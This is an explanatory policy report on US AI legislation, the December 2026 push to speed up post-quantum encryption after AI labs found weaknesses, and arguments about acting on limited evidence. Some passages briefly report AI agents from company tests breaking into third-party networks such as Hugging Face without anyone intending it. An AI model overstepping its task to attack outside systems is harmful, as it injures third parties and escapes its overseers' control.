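Under the SAFE draft, the power to halt models in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem.

If time horizons double every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), they would double 4.5 times during the 18-month wait and grow by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. If a model can do half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours when the law passes, its successor at the end of the wait could do half of those that take about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. This estimate is very sensitive to the doubling time.

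| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (the UK institute's first estimate for cyber tasks) | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| 4.7 months (its revised estimate) | 3.8 | 14 times |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23 times |
| 89 days (METR's estimate since 2024) | 6.2 | 71 times |

None of these numbers is a reliable forecast. The faster trends are based on only a couple of years of models. METR already can't measure the best models reliably, so the trend would have to continue for another four or five doublings beyond the last reliable measurements. Progress has also depended on rapid growth in spending on computation, which can't continue indefinitely. Tasks that take weeks may be harder to train for, since a developer has to wait longer to find out whether an attempt succeeded. The trend would also slow if the companies' pauses became longer or more frequent.

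The trend could also speed up. Wiblin says there is evidence that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027. He therefore wants limits in place within nine months.

A 23-fold increase in task length doesn't mean 23 times as much danger, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and people may still notice an agent that is capable of a longer attack.

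The delay allows time to write the standards, hire evaluators and work out how to test systems that don't exist yet. The European Union had to postpone its high-risk rules for lack of standards, and it could not fine model developers until two years after the AI Act entered into force, so 18 months is not unusually slow for a law, though it may be slow for this technology. Congress could shorten the gap by making incident reporting start immediately, because a company doesn't need a finished testing standard to report that its agents have broken into someone else's network.

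### The administration's case against binding rules

The administration's main argument is about competition. Executive Order 14409 attributes American leadership in AI to a talented industry and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". If the United States slows its companies down and China doesn't, a rival government may end up with the most powerful systems, and American rules will have no effect on them. Trump also sees AI as driving the stock market.

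Security is also an argument against delaying these models, because defenders can use them to find flaws just as attackers can. A delay can leave hospitals, banks and utilities without the tools they need. The order therefore combines early government access with help for organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks. Its stated aim is to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly.

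Trump also argues that new rules are unnecessary. On 14 September he said that existing authorities let the government regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The order lists criminal laws against computer intrusion and fraud that prosecutors can use. For anything beyond that, the administration prefers agreements with companies because it can make them quickly and change them easily, whereas a law written in 2027 might be badly out of date by 2029.

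He is suspicious of the warnings too. He has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson is more cautious, objecting that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation. The administration also wants one light national standard instead of many state laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

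The competition argument is strong against a long pause or a unilateral ban, but much weaker against incident reports, independent audits or secure test environments, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. Better protection against theft would even help the United States keep its lead. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that American companies can slow down a little without falling behind.

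The break-ins pose a problem for the claim that existing law is enough. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or who knowingly cause damage. It fits a criminal who uses an agent to steal data, but less well a company whose agents attack a third party when nobody at the company intended it. California's lawsuit may show that other laws can cover such attacks. If it fails, the case for a new liability rule like the one in the SAFE draft will be stronger.

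Voluntary disclosure had a poor record in 2026. OpenAI's managers kept the German incident quiet for weeks, and a voluntary agreement is least useful when a company has something embarrassing to report. As for Trump's question about motives, executives may believe their own warnings, or they may want rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators supports some of his suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably likely to make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

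The argument for flexible rules is stronger, because the European compute threshold quickly became outdated. That is a reason for Congress to let regulators update thresholds and tests, which they can do while keeping the rules mandatory.

### The November elections and the votes for a law

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some of them were probably thinking about electricity bills, since the question combined AI with data centres and voters also passed more than 40 local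 or state measures to restrict data centres. A September poll by AP and NORC gives clearer evidence of concern about AI, finding that 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast.

The election makes a law more likely, but passing one would still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Even with every Democrat in favor, that could require as many as 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

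Some Republicans are interested in legislation. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE draft, and in September Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over requiring developers to take reasonable precautions. One version would have let the government block a model and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. It would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, whereas the three main bills of December would leave stronger state laws in place.

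Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because they would lose control of the subject. Obernolte and Trahan had already split their 269-page draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have had to pass through eight committees. By mid-September, several had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor.

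## The encryption warning of December 2026

In early December 2026, while Congress was still discussing how to stop a dangerous AI model, the United States government urged organisations to speed up an expensive replacement of their encryption systems. AI companies had privately told officials about weaknesses in encryption methods already in use. Neither the companies nor the government published the details, so nearly everyone who would have to pay for the change had to take the reason on trust.

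### What public-key encryption protects

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two people who already share a secret key can do this easily, but a browser and an online shop that have never been in contact don't share one. Public-key encryption solves this by giving the shop two linked keys. The shop publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other private, because it unscrambles those messages. Browsers and websites use methods like this to agree on a temporary secret key for the rest of their exchange.

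Related methods provide digital signatures. A phone maker signs each software update with its private key, and phones use the public key to check that the update is genuine. An attacker who worked out the private key could sign harmful software, and the phones would accept it.

RSA, one of the two main methods, relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Anyone can split 3,233 into 61 × 53 with a little patience, but the number in RSA-2048, a common version, has 617 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse, and its keys are much shorter. P-256 is a widely used standard version.

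Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) calls their difficulty an open question. People trust the methods largely because decades of attacks have failed, so AI systems that are good at mathematics are a reason to test the methods again.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Its units of information can each be in a combination of 0 and 1, and Shor's method uses these combinations to find a repeating pattern from which the answer can be calculated. Nobody has built one large enough. *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, said some experts expected one within 10 to 20 years.

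Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The leading methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy on a flat sheet of paper, but no practical method is known for hundreds of dimensions. In August 2024 the US standards institute NIST published two lattice standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both require sending more data than the elliptic-curve methods now in use. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with one version of ML-KEM and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic-curve method.

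### Anthropic's result of 30 November

The first AI result that the public saw concerned the replacements for the cryptographic methods in use. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with findings from an unreleased Claude model. One described a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematics behind two of the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and is "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the keys are large enough.

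An invented example shows why this can be harmless. Suppose the old attack takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes n^20. The new attack is about 150 trillion times faster at n = 200, but about 8 billion times slower at n = 100. If real keys have size 100, nobody would use the new attack.

Anthropic said its method was far slower than existing ones at the key sizes used in practice. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, agreed. The group estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the standards.

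The result still mattered for the long term. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic calls it "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". Structured lattices have the extra regularity that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient, and the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that regularity. The review group advised organisations to keep migrating because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

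Outsiders could check this work. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic had given drafts to cryptographers and the government, and it published the main claims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days later the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems hold classified information or support intelligence and military work. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but did not name them.

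On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the faster migration that evening.

The two government statements are compatible. Replacing encryption takes years, so an organisation may have to start at once to be ready for a threat that is still some way off. But people who read only one statement could easily come away with the opposite impression from people who read only the other.

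OpenAI and Anthropic later said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods. They also brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they take the findings seriously.

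### Confirmed facts and unconfirmed reports

There is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because the US agencies and both companies have acknowledged them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British cybersecurity officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. Which methods are affected, and how badly, remains unconfirmed.

RSA-2048 is probably not broken. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that research by OpenAI and Anthropic had not broken it, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The sources are unnamed, and an encryption method can become weaker without being broken.

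Some suspect elliptic curves instead. Valsorda (2026) noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA wanted operators to find uses of P-256 and similar 256-bit curves, but would tolerate RSA and a larger curve for a while. He concluded that the smaller curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst replied that NSA guidance from 2025 already specified the larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory would probably have used the same wording whether or not there was a new attack. This is a strong objection to Valsorda's inference.

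There is some other evidence that P-256 has been broken. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him so. The browser makers Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. They may know of a break, or they may just be taking precautions.

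Even if Schneier's source is right, "broken" can mean very different things. Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack on it takes clearly less work than it was supposed to. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. A machine that does a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for an attack with 2^100 steps and two weeks for one with 2^80. Cryptographers could call P-256 broken in either case, but only the 2^80 attack would let a criminal read someone's messages.

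### Recording data now and reading it later

In "harvest now, decrypt later" collection, an intelligence service records encrypted traffic and stores it until it can break the encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends customers' passport pictures and face scans to an identity verification company. Stolen face scans remain sensitive because customers can't change their faces as they would a stolen password.

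Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the problem into a short inequality. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, migration takes y years and someone will be able to break the old encryption in z years. It is already too late to protect all the data if

x + y > z

The reason is that an organisation keeps using the old encryption until the migration ends in year y. Data sent on that day must stay secret until year x + y, but an attacker can read it from year z.

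| Situation | x | y | z | x + y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 | Five years to spare |
| An AI discovery brings the break forward | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | Too late by three years |
| The same, with a faster migration | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 | Just in time |
| Records that must stay secret for 30 years | 30 | 5 | 20 | 35 | Too late by 15 years |

In the second row, data sent during the first two years is safe because its ten years of secrecy end before the break in year 12, but data sent in the following three years is not. The organisation can't change z and usually can't change x, so it has to shorten y. The fall from 20 to 12 is invented, since nobody outside the companies and the government knows how far the real discoveries moved the date.

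The official timetable was tight even before the warning. A White House memo from June 2026 told federal agencies to move key agreement for their most important systems to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 and most other systems by 2035. The range in GAO's 2024 report puts a code-breaking quantum computer between 2034 and 2044, or 8 to 18 years after the warning. For a system that migrates at the end of 2035, y is 9 years. If its data must stay secret for ten years, x + y is 19 years, which exceeds even the 18 years at the slow end of the range. Systems with the 2035 deadline may hold less sensitive data, which would make x smaller.

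Nobody can forge a signature before the break happens, so for most signatures, migration only has to finish before year z. Equipment with a built-in signature check is harder to migrate because its owner may have to replace the hardware.

### Why the government could act quickly

A replacement already existed. Cryptographers had attacked the new methods in public for years before NIST adopted them, and Cloudflare said 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum protection, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the warning still surprised him because the new algorithms are relatively young. Organisations can reduce the risk of relying on them by using a hybrid, which combines old and new methods so that an attacker has to break both.

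The migration was worth doing even if the AI companies were wrong, because quantum computers threatened the old encryption anyway. But organisations were warned to hurry as well as to migrate, and the case for hurrying depends on evidence they can't see. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the government's priority systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration, without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000 computer upgrades, will cost far more than a planned one and take important systems down.

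Officials also had legal authority. The NSA sets requirements for national security systems and issued its first post-quantum requirements in September 2022 (NSA, 2022). The administration therefore didn't have to rely on companies' promises for these systems, whereas its September accord on AI safety did depend on them. It had less power over other organisations, and banks and hospitals mostly received advice. No AI company had to delay a product, which probably helps explain why the industry supported the government so readily.

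### What the secrecy cost

Anthropic shared its lattice findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, and rumours spread for two weeks before Anthropic published the findings. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces how one rumour, that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048, reached Elon Musk, who replied that he had heard this from a few people. The companies stayed silent, and Ciaran Martin, a former British cybersecurity official, called the situation "a clown show".

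The official warning did not end the confusion. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency. On 3 December, five weeks after publishing a timetable ending in 2035, NIST said it would soon set earlier dates for retiring the old methods. NIST (2026) also expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research "reported by Anthropic", which Soghoian takes to mean the lattice papers.

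Bitcoin fell sharply after the warning, according to bloomingbit. Bitcoin owners use elliptic-curve signatures to authorise payments, so investors had a reason to worry. But there was no public evidence that anyone could work out the private key to a Bitcoin wallet, and investors couldn't tell whether the danger was real.

The most serious drawback of the secrecy is the lack of outside checking. Independent cryptographers published an assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers within hours of their release, but no comparable assessment of the secret findings is public. The agencies reached their conclusion together with the companies involved, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Those companies know the findings best, but they also have an interest in how dangerous their models appear. Many cryptographers also distrust the NSA because documents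 Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had worked to put hidden weaknesses into security standards.

Publishing the methods would help attackers while most organisations still used the old encryption, so there was good reason to withhold them. It is less clear that the government had to withhold the names of the affected algorithms. Attackers could use the names to decide where to look, but defenders could also use them to decide what to replace first, and two companies had already found weaknesses independently.

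Outsiders can sometimes verify that a secret attack works without learning how, by choosing a test key and asking the company to recover its private half. This is only possible if the attack is already practical to carry out. If it isn't, the government could let independent cryptographers read the findings in confidence and publish their conclusions about which methods are affected and how urgent the problem is.

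## When to act before harm is seen: the general arguments

Organisations had good reason to replace their encryption even without the AI companies' discoveries. Few decisions about AI are that easy. Governments usually face the evidence dilemma, in which they must either act on limited evidence or risk waiting too long. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about such decisions for more than 50 years, mostly in relation to the environment.

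### The cost of waiting

Suppose a government can adopt a rule now at a cost of c, and the risk is real with probability p. If the risk is real and the government waits, there is a probability q that a loss L occurs before any rule is in force. Otherwise the government notices the danger in time and pays c for the rule later. If the risk isn't real, waiting costs nothing. On average, acting now is cheaper if

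c < p(qL + (1 − q)c)

The right side is the average cost of waiting. With c = 10 and L = 1,000, it comes to the following.

| Chance that the risk is real (p) | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 25.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 21.8 | 101.0 | 180.2 |

The government should act now wherever the figure is above 10. At p = 5%, it should act now if waiting has a 50% chance of making it too late, and wait if that chance is 10%. The two courses cost the same when q is about 19%. Two officials can therefore agree that a risk has a 5% chance of being real and still disagree about whether to regulate it now, because one expects more warning than the other.

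A capability surprise raises q, because it leaves a government less time to prepare. How fast the government acts matters as much. The FCC dealt with cloned voices in phone calls within weeks, but the European Union took years to gain the power to fine developers of language models. Mosca's inequality for encryption is a similar comparison that uses dates instead of probabilities.

A government can also pay for preparation that would let it act quickly later, such as incident reports, expert staff and a draft law. Suppose this costs 2 and cuts q from 50% to 10%. At p = 5%, the average total is about 7.5, compared with 10 for acting now and 25 for waiting unprepared.

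The calculation overstates the case for early action in some ways. It assumes that the rule works, although a rule written before anyone understands the danger may miss it. At p = 5% and q = 50%, the rule needs about a 40% chance of working to be worth its cost. The calculation also leaves out the value of useful products that the rule keeps off the market. If those are worth 20, the cost of the rule rises to 30 and the government should wait. Finally, the calculation treats c as a single payment, but people will keep paying if the risk turns out not to be real and nobody can repeal the rule.

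It also understates the case for early action by assuming that a later rule costs no more than an early one. Collingridge warned that delay makes control more expensive. If the later rule costs 100 instead of 10, the average cost of waiting at q = 10% rises from 5.5 to 9.5, almost the same as the cost of acting early.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Many people who favour early action appeal to the precautionary principle. The United Nations' 1992 wording rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. After a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, scientists, officials and environmental activists issued a statement that goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

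The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every course, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. Keeping a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others with the disease. A regulator who must avoid every step that might cause serious harm can neither approve the drug nor refuse it.

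Sunstein argues that so many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the good. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, which is why air travel gets more attention than heat waves. The same could be true of AI, since a hostile machine from a film is easier to picture than a medicine that was never discovered.

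Some people also use the principle for their own ends. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoke precaution against American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to the United Nations wording. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), he calls it sensible not to treat a lack of decisive evidence as a sufficient reason to refuse to regulate. He also cites a collection of cases, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide, in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers. His objection therefore supports counting the risks of regulating alongside the risks of waiting, rather than simply waiting. One risk of regulating is that a rule could keep useful software from hospitals or from the people who defend computer networks.

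### Precaution against ruin

The main reply to Sunstein limits the precautionary principle to the worst kind of harm. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve it for harm that could spread through a whole system and that nobody could reverse, such as human extinction. They call this "ruin". For everything else, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

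Caution about risks that could destroy everyone doesn't rule out crossing the road, despite the common complaint that it would. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but her mistake doesn't spread to other people, who may even learn from it. Nobody would survive to learn from a mistake that destroyed everyone. For the same reason, Taleb and colleagues don't accept a good safety record as evidence against ruin unless it is very long.

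They argue against accepting small risks of ruin because the risks accumulate when repeated. If each of n gambles has a probability ε of ruin, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand, the chance of ruin is about 10% over 1,000 gambles and 63% over 10,000. Each gamble may look reasonable, but a society that keeps accepting gambles of this size will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

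Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it is permanent, so any probability of ruin above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But the same reasoning can also count against a ban. Suppose that developing a technology carries a tiny chance of human extinction, and that banning it does too, because people might have needed it to stop a pandemic. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing them gives no reason to choose either, which is the paralysis Sunstein described. Treating the loss as very large but finite avoids this problem, and the sizes of the probabilities then matter again.

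Which risks count as ruin is also open to dispute. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in this category and wanted them severely restricted, but they thought the harm from nuclear power was comparatively limited. Most of the AI harms governments have dealt with so far would not qualify. A wrongful arrest or a fraudulent phone call is serious, but it is local, and a court can compensate the victim. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody could shut down, might qualify.

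Even then, Taleb and colleagues are wary of active remedies, since a measure added to prevent a disaster can create new risks. They prefer to remove the source of the danger or use barriers to stop a failure from spreading. For AI, this reasoning favours isolating a dangerous system, or not building it, over building a second system to guard the first.

### Planning for the worst case

Sunstein moved some way towards this position. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) accepts special precautions against the worst outcomes when catastrophe is possible. His later articles examine maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to the abstract of *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but attractive under a few conditions, for example when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

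The rule is most tempting when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With one option, a person either gets $100 or is shot. With the other, they get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

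Gardiner's example works because the extra $50 hardly matters. He follows the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable if three conditions hold together: the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

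Advanced AI may meet the first and third conditions, but people disagree about the second. Someone who expects AI to cure common cancers would lose far more by giving it up than someone who expects slightly better office software. Sunstein warns against eliminating a worst case if doing so also eliminates a possible "miracle". People who are optimistic about AI's benefits therefore have less reason to support a ban than others who are equally worried about its dangers.

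The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists redundancy among the main objections to such principles. The calculation at the start of this section partly supports this objection, because an ordinary comparison of costs already favours early action when L is large enough. A precautionary principle adds something only where officials can't estimate the numbers or tend to leave out the worst outcomes.

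### The value of keeping options open

Irreversible decisions deserve extra caution even when disaster is not a concern. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wild land.

In a similar hypothetical case, a dam would bring a gain of 5 this year and 60 afterwards, but would permanently flood a valley. The valley is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and a survey will show which by next year.

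- If the government builds now, it gains 65 and loses a valley worth 50 on average, for a net gain of 15.
- If it waits, it gives up the 5. Half the time the survey finds nothing of value, and it builds the dam and gains 60. Otherwise it keeps the valley and gains nothing from the dam. The average is 30.

If a government considered only whether to build now or not at all, it would build, since 15 is better than nothing. Waiting is worth twice as much because the government can use what it learns. Economists call the value of being able to use later information "option value". It exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks, but it disappears if the government will learn nothing while it waits.

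This supports caution about irreversible steps in AI. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Sunstein draws a general rule from this reasoning in a 2006 article: when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should give something up to keep the ability to prevent it later.

The same reasoning counts against rules that are hard to undo. With a permanent ban, or a large agency built around one theory of the danger, regulators give up the chance to use later evidence. A compute threshold that a regulator can change, or a law that expires after a few years, keeps more options open than a number fixed in a statute. California's staged permits for driverless cars let officials expand a company's service or suspend it.

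It isn't always obvious whether a step is reversible. A six-month pause in training looks easy to end, but it can have permanent effects if a company loses its lead to a rival or patients die while a treatment is delayed. Deployment can also be hard to reverse, since a dangerous model may be much harder to withdraw once hospitals and banks depend on it.

Until 2023, the US government's instructions for analysing regulations suggested that an agency short of data might put off a decision until it had studied the matter further, but added that delay also has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency would need to estimate the costs and benefits of delay, but usually cannot because of the same lack of data that makes it want to wait.

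### Slow adoption of a risky technology

Arrow and Fisher considered a single project. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended this kind of reasoning to a technology that many industries can use. Their paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) assumes that the technology makes industries more productive but might cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether it will, but people learn more over time. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one.

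Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows. Without regulation, businesses adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they may cause. Applying the same tax or rule to every industry helps but is generally not enough, since a failure does more harm in some industries than in others.

The most surprising result is that a more promising technology can call for slower adoption. It depends on the damage being large and growing in proportion to the technology's productivity, so that faster improvement raises the future damage but not the immediate gain from adopting. Suppose a company gains 10 by adopting a system this year instead of next year, but there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous. If it is, a company that has already adopted it cannot avoid a loss next year of 80 if the system has doubled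 in power, or 120 if it has tripled. The expected loss is 8 if the system doubles in power, so early adoption pays, but 12 if it triples, so the company should wait.

How far this applies to AI depends on how people learn about the dangers. Slow adoption lets them learn with little harm if laboratory tests and limited use reveal the dangers, but if only wide use does, it also delays the evidence. The result is also about adoption by businesses, whereas the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test inside OpenAI, so a tax on AI in hospitals or banks would not have affected them. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is therefore stronger for rules about where companies may use AI than for rules about what developers may build.

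### Resilience instead of probabilities

All these calculations need at least a rough estimate of how likely the danger is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, deny that anyone has such an estimate for catastrophes caused by human-level AI. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they write in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues.

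An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and observation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory, so their percentages are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives this argument some support. The median AI expert there put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

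In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because organisations need time to change how they work. They want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because that creates single points of failure.

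They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making the model refuse. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster. An email provider that sees the same message going to thousands of strangers has a better chance of stopping it.

The best reply is that a government that refuses to give a probability must still decide whether to act. In the example at the start, with q = 50%, waiting is the better choice only if p is below about 2%. A government that waits is acting as if it believed p was that low.

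A government often doesn't need an exact estimate of a rule's benefits to decide whether to adopt it. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, in which regulators check only whether their decision would change within the range of plausible values. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits fall.

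By this method, and using the tournament's forecasts, a rule that removed the risk of extinction entirely would be worth its cost if the loss from extinction were at least 33 times that cost on the experts' figure, or about 260 times on the superforecasters'. Human extinction is bad enough that a duty to report incidents would easily pass both tests, even if it removed only a small part of the risk. A worldwide halt to AI development would be extremely expensive and might not work, so whether it passes could depend on which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore has most force in cases like the halt, where unreliable forecasts could change the decision.

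Resilience reduces the loss L, which is useful whatever p is, but it can't help anyone recover from extinction. It also takes time to build. A hospital has to make backups before its network is attacked, so resilience is itself a form of early action. Slow adoption gives little protection from harms that don't require wide use, such as an attack by a single criminal group.

The two sides are closer on practical policy than they appear. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Both sides supported transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to track the industry better.

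### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, whereas the previous arguments leave governments free to decide. They say precaution has become a general principle of international law that covers any serious and irreversible threat, even if scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. Human rights law also requires states to protect life, which in their view includes regulating private companies that may endanger it.

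They have some authority for the first part. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of care and said the duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal advised that states must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Druzin and colleagues also recall the island states that feared the proof "will kill us", as Vanuatu's ambassador put it, and pressed for a climate treaty in 1991, when the science was less settled.

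Their own footnotes show how much is still in dispute:

- Status. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law.
- Subject. Most of the treaties and rulings concern the environment or public health. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist in the principle, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it reaches no further than the environment.
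- Force. Lawyers disagree about whether precaution obliges a state to act or only permits it to.
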